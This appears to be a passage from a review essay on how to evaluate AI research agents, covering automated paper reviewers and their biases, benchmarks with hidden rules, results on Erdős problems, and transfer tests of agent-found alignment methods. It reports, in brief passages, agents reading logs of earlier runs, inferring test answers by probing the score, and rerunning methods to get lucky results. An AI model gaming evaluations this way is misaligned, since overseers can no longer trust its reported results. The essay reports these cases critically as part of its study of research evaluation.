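Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, point out a further weakness. Automatically written papers are cheap to produce, so a developer can submit many and report only the acceptances. Yamada and colleagues avoided this by submitting to only one venue and publishing how many papers they submitted and how many were accepted. Another system, Zochi, had a paper accepted at ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing, but accounts of the human involvement differ. Kirgis and colleagues list manuscript preparation, internal review and replies to reviewers, while Yamada and colleagues say people also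 steered Zochi's experiments and made its figures.

### The Automated Reviewer

Human reviewers are too scarce to score every paper that a system can write, so Yamada and colleagues built an Automated Reviewer from o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model. It works in two steps:

1. The model reads the text of a paper with the NeurIPS reviewing guidelines and writes five separate reviews. Each gives scores for such things as soundness and presentation, lists strengths and weaknesses, and recommends acceptance or rejection.
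2. The same model, in the role of the area chair who weighs up the reviews at a conference, combines the five into a final review and decision.

Combining five reviews from the same model and prompt reduces random variation but does not remove a preference that all five share. The Automated Reviewer does not search the literature or see the code and logs.

Yamada and colleagues compared its decisions with ICLR's on 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024, which o4-mini may have seen in training, and on papers from 2025, after its knowledge cutoff. Their main measure was balanced accuracy:

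balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of accepted papers it accepts + share of rejected papers it rejects)

A reviewer that guesses or rejects everything scores about 50 per cent. The human figures below come from the NeurIPS experiment, with one committee's decisions counted as correct and the other's judged against them.

| Measure | Human committee | Automated Reviewer, 2017–2024 | Automated Reviewer, 2025 |
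|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 69% | 66% |
| Rejected papers it would accept (false positives) | 17% | 45% | 52% |
| Accepted papers it would reject (false negatives) | 52% | 17% | 17% |
| Ordinary accuracy | 73% | 65% | 63% |

Human reviewers and the Automated Reviewer have similar balanced accuracies but make almost opposite errors. Human reviewers reject about half of the papers that another committee would accept, while the Automated Reviewer accepts about half of the papers that ICLR rejected. On the older papers, rejecting everything would have matched the Automated Reviewer's ordinary accuracy of 65 per cent.

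In its announcement, Sakana AI calls the Automated Reviewer "as reliable as human reviewers" and points to its F1 score, which combines the share of good papers a reviewer accepts with the share of its acceptances that are right. The Automated Reviewer scored 0.62 on the older ICLR papers and 0.67 on the newer ones, compared with 0.49 for human reviewers at NeurIPS. But F1 rises with the share of good papers in the sample, which was about 35 and 44 per cent in the ICLR sets and 27 per cent at NeurIPS. With the same error rates as on the older and newer ICLR papers, the Automated Reviewer would score about 0.54 and 0.51 on the NeurIPS mix, so most of its apparent lead comes from the difference in the share of good papers.

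The balance between the two kinds of error also depends on the prompt. In a test with single reviews, telling the reviewer to accept papers when uncertain raised the false positive rate from 45 to 88 per cent. Telling it to reject them when uncertain lowered the false positive rate to 18 per cent, but raised the false negative rate from 15 to 41 per cent. With its normal prompt, the Automated Reviewer rejected all three workshop papers. After Yamada and colleagues adjusted the prompt for a workshop, it accepted one, which was the one the human reviewers had favoured. This is encouraging, but picking one of the three at random would have matched their choice a third of the time.

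### What these error rates do to a selected set

Suppose a system writes 100 papers, of which 10 deserve acceptance, and the error rates above apply. If π is the share of good papers, *s* the chance of accepting a good one and *f* the chance of accepting a poor one, the share of good papers among those accepted is

πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

| Reviewer | Good papers accepted | Poor papers accepted | Good share of those accepted |
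|---|---|---|---|
| Human committee | 4.8 | 15.3 | 24% |
| Automated Reviewer, 2017–2024 rates | 8.3 | 40.5 | 17% |
| Automated Reviewer, 2025 rates | 8.3 | 46.8 | 15% |
| Single model review, told to reject when uncertain | 5.9 | 16.2 | 27% |

If 10 of 100 papers are good, the Automated Reviewer would accept 55 at its 2025 rates, and about 47 of those would be poor. About 15 per cent of its selection would be good, which is only slightly better than the 10 per cent expected from picking at random. It works better as a first filter, because it would remove 45 papers and lose fewer than two good ones. If a human committee then read the remaining 55, and its errors were independent of the Automated Reviewer's, about one in three of the papers it accepted would be good. The gain would be smaller if clear writing makes both people and models more likely to accept poor papers.

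A search that selected and revised papers by this score could do worse, because it would favour features that raise the score without improving the research. The error rates also come from human-written papers. People who write carefully may often run careful experiments too, but a language model can write a polished account of a badly designed experiment.

### Do more search and newer models give better papers?

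Yamada and colleagues used the Automated Reviewer to score papers that the AI Scientist wrote with different language models. Scores rose with the model's release date, which accounted for about half of the variation (R² = 0.517). Sakana AI calls this trend a scaling law. Scores for papers from recent models approached the borderline for acceptance at a workshop.

Using Claude Sonnet 4, they also varied the size of the tree search, allowing a total of 4, 8, 16 or 32 nodes in the last two stages of experiments. Scores rose with the number of nodes. At each size, the system wrote two papers on each of three ideas, and the Automated Reviewer scored every paper five times. They calculated the error bars as if these 30 scores were independent, although they came from only six papers. If the five scores for a paper were nearly identical, the true uncertainty would be about √5, or 2.2, times as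 large as the error bars show. It would be larger still if the score depended mostly on the idea.

A larger problem is that language models judge both the experiments and the finished paper. One model chooses which experiments to develop, partly by the quality of their plots, and another scores the paper. Searching more nodes may produce better science, or just more chances to find results that make a tidy paper. Newer models may do better experiments, write better prose, or both. Yamada and colleagues did not have people score these papers. A blind human comparison of papers from small and large searches, all written up by the same model, would help distinguish these explanations.

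### Whether presentation sways model reviewers

Other experiments give reason to doubt that model reviewers respond only to the research. *LLM-REVal* (2025) simulated repeated rounds of review and revision, and found that model reviewers gave higher scores to papers written by language models, whichever model did the reviewing. It then asked people to compare 15 pairs of human and machine papers on the same topics, chosen because the models had scored the machine paper higher by the widest margins. People chose the human paper in 56.7 per cent of cases and the machine paper in 33.3 per cent. With so few pairs, this doesn't prove that the human papers were better, but people did not share the models' preference for the machine papers.

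The model reviewers also undervalued some human papers, which kept getting low scores even after several rounds of revision. Real ICLR reviewers had given those papers about 5 out of 10, and the conference had accepted one of them.

*Style over Substance?* (2026) tests presentation more directly by rewriting papers while keeping their research content the same. The rewrites changed the outcomes of the model reviews. This is better evidence that style affects reviews than a comparison of human and machine papers, which also differ in content. It also suggests that a system could easily game an automated reviewer by trying several wordings and keeping the one with the highest score.

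Model reviewers are often more generous than people, but the size of the difference varies by model. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) counted phrases such as "highly recommend" and "significant contribution" in reviews of ICLR papers. They appeared in 47 of 50 reviews by Llama, 21 of 50 by Qwen, 16 of 50 by GPT and 44 of 192 by people. GPT also referred to specific figures, tables and equations more often than people did, while Llama rarely did. *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (2025) found that machine reviews were less specific than human ones and less closely tied to the paper, so this lack of specificity may also depend on the model.

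In an experiment with over 1,000 economics papers, *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (2025) found that three of four models favoured well-known authors, and all four favoured prominent institutions, even for papers of equal quality. All four could still distinguish papers in ranked journals from those in unranked ones, so they had some ability to judge quality. Editors can remove this bias towards reputation by hiding names and affiliations, though the writing style remains visible.

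These biases may also affect human peer review. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) describes an analysis in which at least 15.8 per cent of ICLR reviews were written with AI assistance. Their scores were about 0.14 points higher than those in human reviews of the same papers, and they increased the chance of acceptance by 3.1 per cent. The paper also cites evidence in favour of model reviewers. GPT-4's comments overlapped with a human reviewer's about as much as two human reviewers' comments did with each other.

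### Two rejections by researchers who knew the question

Kirgis and colleagues tried a more thorough kind of review. They gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished NeurIPS 2026 submissions. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agents' papers. Because the submissions were unpublished, the agents could not look up the answers. The agents were general-purpose and did not use tree or evolutionary search, so this is a test of machine research and of reviewing, not of a search policy.

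One question was whether researchers can divide a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing its weights. The other was how to raise an alarm when TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tabular data, becomes less accurate on new data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 with six days, $3,000 for model calls, additional GPU credit and full web access.

| Criterion | Personality traits | Accuracy alarm |
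|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

The personality paper used five hand-picked traits, and its results did not extend to ten. It trained models on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting words typical of it, which is close to circular. The training texts were few, and the agent had made them. The other paper tested a handful of signals inside TabPFN and concluded from their failure that no such signal could work. Its own alarm closely resembled published methods. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data but only 0.60 on real ones.

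The agents ran hundreds of experiments, fixed almost all of their technical problems and reported negative results openly, so these failures were not due to programming or dishonesty. But the agent working on personality settled on an approach after five hours, although it had planned 42 hours of exploration, and both agents left more than half of their budget for model calls unspent.

The agents also had model reviewers, which found many of the same faults. A reviewing agent that saw only the finished paper never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds, though it mostly gave a "weak reject" and the human experts were harsher. The writing agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning their experiments. They also gave too much weight to an outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which had recommended acceptance of early drafts. Both papers were poor, so a program that rejected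 everything would have looked just as good as the stricter reviewers, and the study can't show whether those reviewers can tell good papers from bad ones.

Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail. The graders were co-authors of the study, knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way. One remarked, in a comment he would have left out of a real review, that the agent's paper missed the point of his own paper. The graders did not assess another human team's attempt at the same question, which would have shown how strict they were. The agents also had to submit a paper even if they had nothing worth publishing.

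However, the specific faults are serious whoever wrote the papers, and Kirgis and colleagues published the reviews so that others can check them. They also repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software. That agent improved on the earlier attempt by using real data with changed conditions, but its experiments were still too small and it made no new contribution. The study did not include Anthropic's strongest model at the time, so the result may not hold for stronger models.

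### What a reviewer can find without rerunning the work

A careful reader can judge whether a paper is clear, its claims are plausible and its conclusions follow from the reported results. For example, the circular measure of personality and the generalisation from a few failed signals to all possible ones were both visible in the text. An expert may also recognise an old method, although the studies of machine-generated ideas found that reviewers often miss one that has a new name.

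Other faults are not visible in the paper. The agent working on TabPFN compared its alarm with its own version of a rival method, even though the original code was public. The reviewer asked whether the two versions performed equally well, which can be checked only by running both. Yamada and colleagues report that in an earlier set of language-modelling experiments, the AI Scientist often wrote code that gave a model access to part of the text it was supposed to predict. The resulting scores were impressive but meaningless. When given only the paper, Luo and colleagues' automatic auditor detected faults of this kind little better than chance.

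## Tests of transfer, replication and use

Some faults show up only when someone repeats the work or tries the result in a new setting. Researchers have put agents in artificial worlds with invented laws, given them unsolved problems, and tested the methods the agents found on other models. Most of the agents below do not use tree or evolutionary search, but the same tests suit any system that uses scores to guide its search.

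### Simulated worlds with hidden rules

A system's ability to discover laws of nature is hard to test, because a language model may remember a known law and nobody can check an answer about an unknown one. In *An AI Scientist Benchmark* (2026), Rowstron and Chadha of ARIA, a British public agency that funds research, avoid both problems by inventing the laws. They built five virtual worlds, for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships, each with about five rules unlike those on Earth. They keep the rules secret so that future models can't learn them in training.

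Their agent, Albert, has three to six instruments in each world, which carry out actions or return measurements. A language model plays several roles:

1. An Explorer makes some first observations.
2. A Theorist reads the results so far and proposes several hypotheses, each with an experiment.
3. A Director picks a hypothesis to test, or submits a theory if the work seems complete.
4. A Technician runs the experiment.

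Steps 2 to 4 repeat for up to 24 hours. Each model gets three runs in every world, and only the best one counts. Language models then compare the submitted theory with the true rules, and people check some of the verdicts.

GPT-5.5 found all five chemistry rules and all but one of the causal rules. Gemini 3.5 Flash found every causal rule but only two of the chemistry rules. In the ecology, genetics and physics worlds, neither model found more than three of the five rules. If every world had exactly five rules, GPT-5.5 would have found at most 18 out of 25 and Gemini 3.5 Flash at most 16. The models could not have looked up the rules, so these results are good evidence that they can learn from experiments.

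The scoring is generous, though. A model whose three runs find one, two and four rules gets credit for four, although its average is 2.3. Wrong rules also don't lower the score. A theory with three true rules and two false ones scores the same as one with only the true three, but a scientist who didn't know the answers couldn't tell which of the five to believe. Rowstron and Chadha acknowledge this and would like to add penalties for false claims.

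In early runs, some agents found the logs of previous attempts and tried to read them instead of doing their own experiments. This meant the three runs were no longer independent, so the researchers now isolate each run.

In a separate test, Albert mixes 40 compounds to make the best possible material, and every experiment lowers its score. Its measurements contain random errors, but the simulator calculates the final score without those errors, so a lucky reading doesn't raise it. Rowstron and Chadha ran each setup 50 times with each of four models. Letting Albert write its own programs, or carry general advice from one run to the next, helped surprisingly little.

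The virtual worlds are completely observable and follow only a few exact rules. A real laboratory has contaminated samples and faulty instruments, and a short, complete theory of what it studies may not exist.

### Open problems and the failures nobody announces

Open problems test systems on real questions. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes the AI solutions announced so far as an "existence proof" that AI can make important contributions to mathematics. But it is hard to tell from announced solutions how often a system succeeds because, as the mathematician Terence Tao complained in a 2026 lecture, "Successes are announced and failures are not." A company that announces five solutions has a success rate of 50 per cent if it tried ten problems and 0.5 per cent if it tried 1,000.

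*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses a list of problems fixed in advance. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Paul Erdős's problems, chose 68 of the 652 that were still open. He picked problems that seemed especially difficult and interesting, and whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A model has one attempt to prove or disprove each problem in Lean, without internet access, and the attempt ends after $300 or 72 hours.

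A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets or a different setup, and it solved three more problems. They report these three solutions separately from the benchmark score.

| Problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
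|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra's two successes in 68 attempts are unlikely to be luck, because it solved problems 74 and 126 every time when the attempts were repeated. The other four models failed on both. The six disproofs of problem 74 also seem to contain three different arguments, so Astra was not repeating one lucky idea.

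Problem 1, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest of *n* such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The powers of 2 give a fraction of a half, and the best earlier construction lowered it to about 22 per cent. Astra proved that the fraction can be arbitrarily small, which disproves the conjecture.

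Besides the five problems that were solved, Adamczewski and Bloom tried 56 of the other 63 between two and five times each, and all 172 attempts failed. The successful and failed attempts together cost over $220,000, or more than $44,000 per solved problem. The benchmark run alone cost about $20,000, or $10,000 for each problem solved in that run.

A success rate also depends on what counts as a problem. Tsoukalas and colleagues' system proved or disproved nine of 353 formal statements, but the 353 included variants and parts of problems. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the nine statements belong to seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously solved.

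Requiring proofs in Lean may cause the benchmark to miss some correct ideas. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of the unit distance conjecture, which an OpenAI model resolved with an 18-page proof. The later Lean version has 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that the paper could cite. The benchmark also supplies the questions, so it doesn't test whether a system can find worthwhile questions itself.

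By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. Astra's 3 per cent measures one attempt with a $300 budget, whereas the 17 include solutions found by any method at any cost, so the two results are compatible. Future models may be trained on the published proofs, in which case Epoch AI can leave out the solved problems and compare all models on the rest.

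A failure on an open problem is hard to interpret because the problem may be beyond anybody's reach. The First Proof project avoids this by using questions whose answers its contributors had found but never published. In its second round, the organisers ran four AI systems on ten questions, and 30 experts reviewed the answers without knowing their source. Seven questions received at least one answer that passed. The failures are easier to interpret because they were all on questions with known, short proofs, but ten questions are too few to estimate a success rate precisely.

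### What beating a published score establishes

The record scores that AIRA2's developers audited came from *AIRS-Bench* (2026). For each of its 20 tasks, an agent receives training data and test inputs, but no starting code. In the benchmark's first trials, agents beat the best human result on four tasks and fell short on the other 16. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) gives the standard limit as 24 hours on one Nvidia H200 processor.

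AIRA2 did better, with six clean improvements. But Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran it on eight H200s for about 72 hours, which is 24 times the standard processor time. The rise from four to six therefore can't show that AIRA2 searches better than the earlier agents.

Even a valid win over the best recorded result shows only that a program made better predictions on one dataset. AIRA2's winning programs mostly combined known techniques, such as averaging several models, and the researchers compare this approach to that of Kaggle competitors. In forecasting demand for shared rides, for example, AIRA2 averaged eight neural networks and lowered the error by 10 per cent, from 1.19 to 1.07.

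Averaging alone could produce a gain of this size. Suppose the errors of each forecast have standard deviation *e*, and the errors of any two forecasts have correlation ρ. The average of *m* forecasts then has errors with standard deviation

e × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / m)

If a single forecast has an error of *e*, averaging eight forecasts with a correlation of 0.7 reduces the error to about 0.86*e*, an improvement of 14 per cent. To find out whether AIRA2 had a better forecasting method, the researchers would also have to average the forecasts of eight copies of the published method, using the same computing time.

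The largest clean gain, 29 per cent, was in predicting how far a molecule's electrons spread out. The program that achieved it also averaged neural networks, but added a simple formula based on the positions and charges of the atoms. If the formula caused much of the gain, chemists could add it to other models. Retraining the program without the formula would show how much it contributed.

A higher score is still useful to anyone who needs the predictions. It is weaker evidence of a scientific advance, especially if the published method was designed to test one new idea and not to get the lowest possible error.

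### Anthropic's researchers: from small models to production

Anthropic has tested more directly whether methods found by agents work elsewhere. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents the problem of training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. It resembles a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Anthropic presented the work in April 2026 in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). The agents' score was

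performance gap recovered = (new method − weak model) / (strong model with correct labels − weak model)

If the weak model is right 60 per cent of the time and the strong one reaches 80 per cent with correct labels, a method that reaches 75 per cent recovers 0.75 of the gap.

Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel, each starting from a different broad direction. They chose their own experiments, read the training logs and shared findings and code. When they weren't assigned directions, they soon settled on a few similar ideas and scored lower. Wen and colleagues say evolutionary search, by contrast, may drop an idea after a bad score even when the problem is a setting that could be found in the logs and easily fixed. They compared the agents with evolutionary search in development runs, not in a full experiment.

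After five days and about $18,000, the agents' best method recovered 0.97 of the gap on judging which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. But the agents could submit predictions and see their scores as often as they liked, which, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge, turned the test set into a validation set. Some agents worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score.

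The tests on other tasks are therefore more informative. The researchers applied two of the agents' methods to checking mathematics and computer code, changing only the settings. The best method worked on both tasks. The other worked on mathematics but failed on code, because it relied on the strong model's untrained predictions, which were much worse for code.

Wen and colleagues then tried one of the better methods, which had recovered 0.78 of the gap, on Claude Sonnet 4.0 with Anthropic's production training system. This method estimates when the weak model's labels are likely to be wrong and corrects them using the strong model's preferences. The gain was 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They suspect that they failed to elicit clear preferences from the larger model, so a better version might still work. They did not report a production test of the method that recovered 0.97.

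### Ten alignment failures and a larger set of tests

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Yueh-Han, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) has better safeguards. In this study, agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, in small language models. For each behaviour, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods, saw the resulting scores and built on one another's code for up to 48 hours, a process the researchers call hill-climbing. Each training run took about half an hour.

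The search used three to five benchmarks for each behaviour. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated the fraction of the gap to a perfect score that a method closed, then combined these fractions with a geometric mean. A method that closes 0.6 of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third has an ordinary average of 0.4 but a geometric mean of 0, so an agent can't score above 0 without improving on every benchmark. When agents optimised a single benchmark, the gains did not generalise.

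On all ten behaviours, the method with the best search score also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark, which the agents never saw. The researchers then used the held-out scores to choose which methods to test further, and relied on two tests that had not influenced that choice. In one, they applied the methods to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large, and the gains remained. In the other, they used Petri, a tool in which one language model makes up difficult conversations and another grades the replies. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every behaviour.

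This is good evidence of transfer, but the check for side effects was weak. A method failed only if it clearly harmed the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. Each test had 200 to 300 questions, so a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points could pass. The models became worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop is within its margin of error, but chance is unlikely to explain all ten.

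The comparison with human researchers is uneven. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception, while human researchers closed 20 per cent. Only the agents could revise their methods after each score. Their result is also the best of about 150 scored methods, which Yueh-Han and colleagues say biases it upwards. The paper's monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, and in 26 of those cases the agent had rerun the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

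The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65 per cent on Petri, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. In this experiment Petri guided the search, so the 65 per cent is a validation score. They did not test whether the improvement would last through extensive further training, which a company would need to know before using the method.

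### Checking a result and repeating a search

Outside groups can repeat a search, as well as check its result, to learn whether it succeeds again. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price were the first to get GPT-5.4 Pro to solve a problem from FrontierMath: Open Problems, another of Epoch AI's collections. *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that Epoch AI then ran the problem in its own software. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all solved it at least some of the time, so the success did not depend on one lucky conversation or one company's model.

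Other people may also use a result to produce something new. Dumas and Pernet, for example, converted AlphaEvolve's matrix formula into one without complex numbers. Bloom restated Astra's disproof of problem 1 in terms of lattices (regular grids of points) and found this a more natural way to understand it. Such work is good evidence that a result has value outside the search, but it takes time to appear and is hard to count.

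Some results have failed in later tests, including those for the evolved scaffolds of Gideoni and colleagues and the method that Wen and colleagues tried in production. Both teams were testing their own results, so neither test was an independent replication.

In biology, chemistry and materials science, a finding usually has to work in a laboratory. Li's calibration framework covers robotic laboratories such as A-Lab, which makes inorganic materials, and systems that suggest drugs for people to test. A successful experiment shows that a system made its target, or that a drug had an effect, under the reported conditions, but not that the material is new or the drug is a safe treatment. If a drug slows the growth of cancer cells in a dish, another laboratory could repeat the test with its own cells and supplies, but animal studies and clinical trials would still have to follow. Li also notes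 that robotic laboratories have revealed how many resources it takes to interpret experiments and review whether others can reproduce them.

### A plan for testing a 5 per cent improvement

Suppose an evolutionary search finds a new way to train the tomato classifier. Its developers make four claims, each of which can fail separately. They say that the classifier makes 5 per cent fewer errors, so it is wrong on 19 per cent of photographs instead of 20. They attribute this to the method giving more weight to photographs that are difficult for the network to classify. They also say that the method is new and that it works for networks of any size.

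1. **Simple baseline.** The team tunes the standard training method with the same budget as the search. If the standard method also reaches 19 per cent, the claim of a better method fails. The team also runs independent sampling with that budget. If sampling finds an equally good method, the new method may still be useful, but evolution was not necessary to find it.

2. **Repeated runs.** The team trains both versions with new random seeds. To have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real gain of size *d*, it needs roughly 16 × (s/d)² runs of each, where *s* is the standard deviation between runs. If both *s* and *d* are one percentage point, that means 16 runs of each. An average gain of 0.2 points would then have a 95 per cent interval from about −0.5 to 0.9. This excludes the claimed gain of 1.0, so the claim fails. An average gain of 0.5 would leave the question open.

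3. **Untouched test.** The team fixes both methods and scores them once on photographs from greenhouses that played no part in the search. If two classifiers disagree on a tenth of the photographs, detecting a one-point difference takes about 8,000 of them. The claim fails if the interval for the gain on these photographs excludes one point.

4. **New model size.** The team trains a network five times as large with both methods and tunes both equally. If the interval again excludes a 5 per cent reduction in errors, the claim about networks of any size is false. The method may still help with the original network.

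5. **Ablation of the claimed cause.** The new method also trains for longer, so the team tests each change alone. Suppose longer training lowers the error from 20 to 19.1 per cent, and the extra weight for difficult photographs lowers it only to 19.9. The improvement is real, but the developers' explanation is wrong.

6. **Literature check.** Experts look for the method under other names, including in fields that don't study plants. An earlier paper with the same method would defeat the claim of novelty but not the gain in accuracy. This claim is in trouble from the start, because giving difficult examples more weight is the idea behind boosting, a family of techniques from the 1990s.

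7. **Outside replication.** Another group writes its own code from the description and uses its own photographs. It first has to show that its version of the standard method works properly, or a failure would mean little. If it then finds no gain, it runs the original code on the same photographs. If the original code shows no gain either, the improvement does not carry over to those photographs. If only the original code works, the description has left out something important.

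The team should not drop the claim just because one result is not statistically significant. Steps 2, 3, 4 and 7 each measure the gain again. If each step has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true 5 per cent gain, and the results are independent, a method with that gain will pass all four only 41 per cent of the time. The team should reject the claimed gain only if the interval excludes it, and otherwise collect more data.
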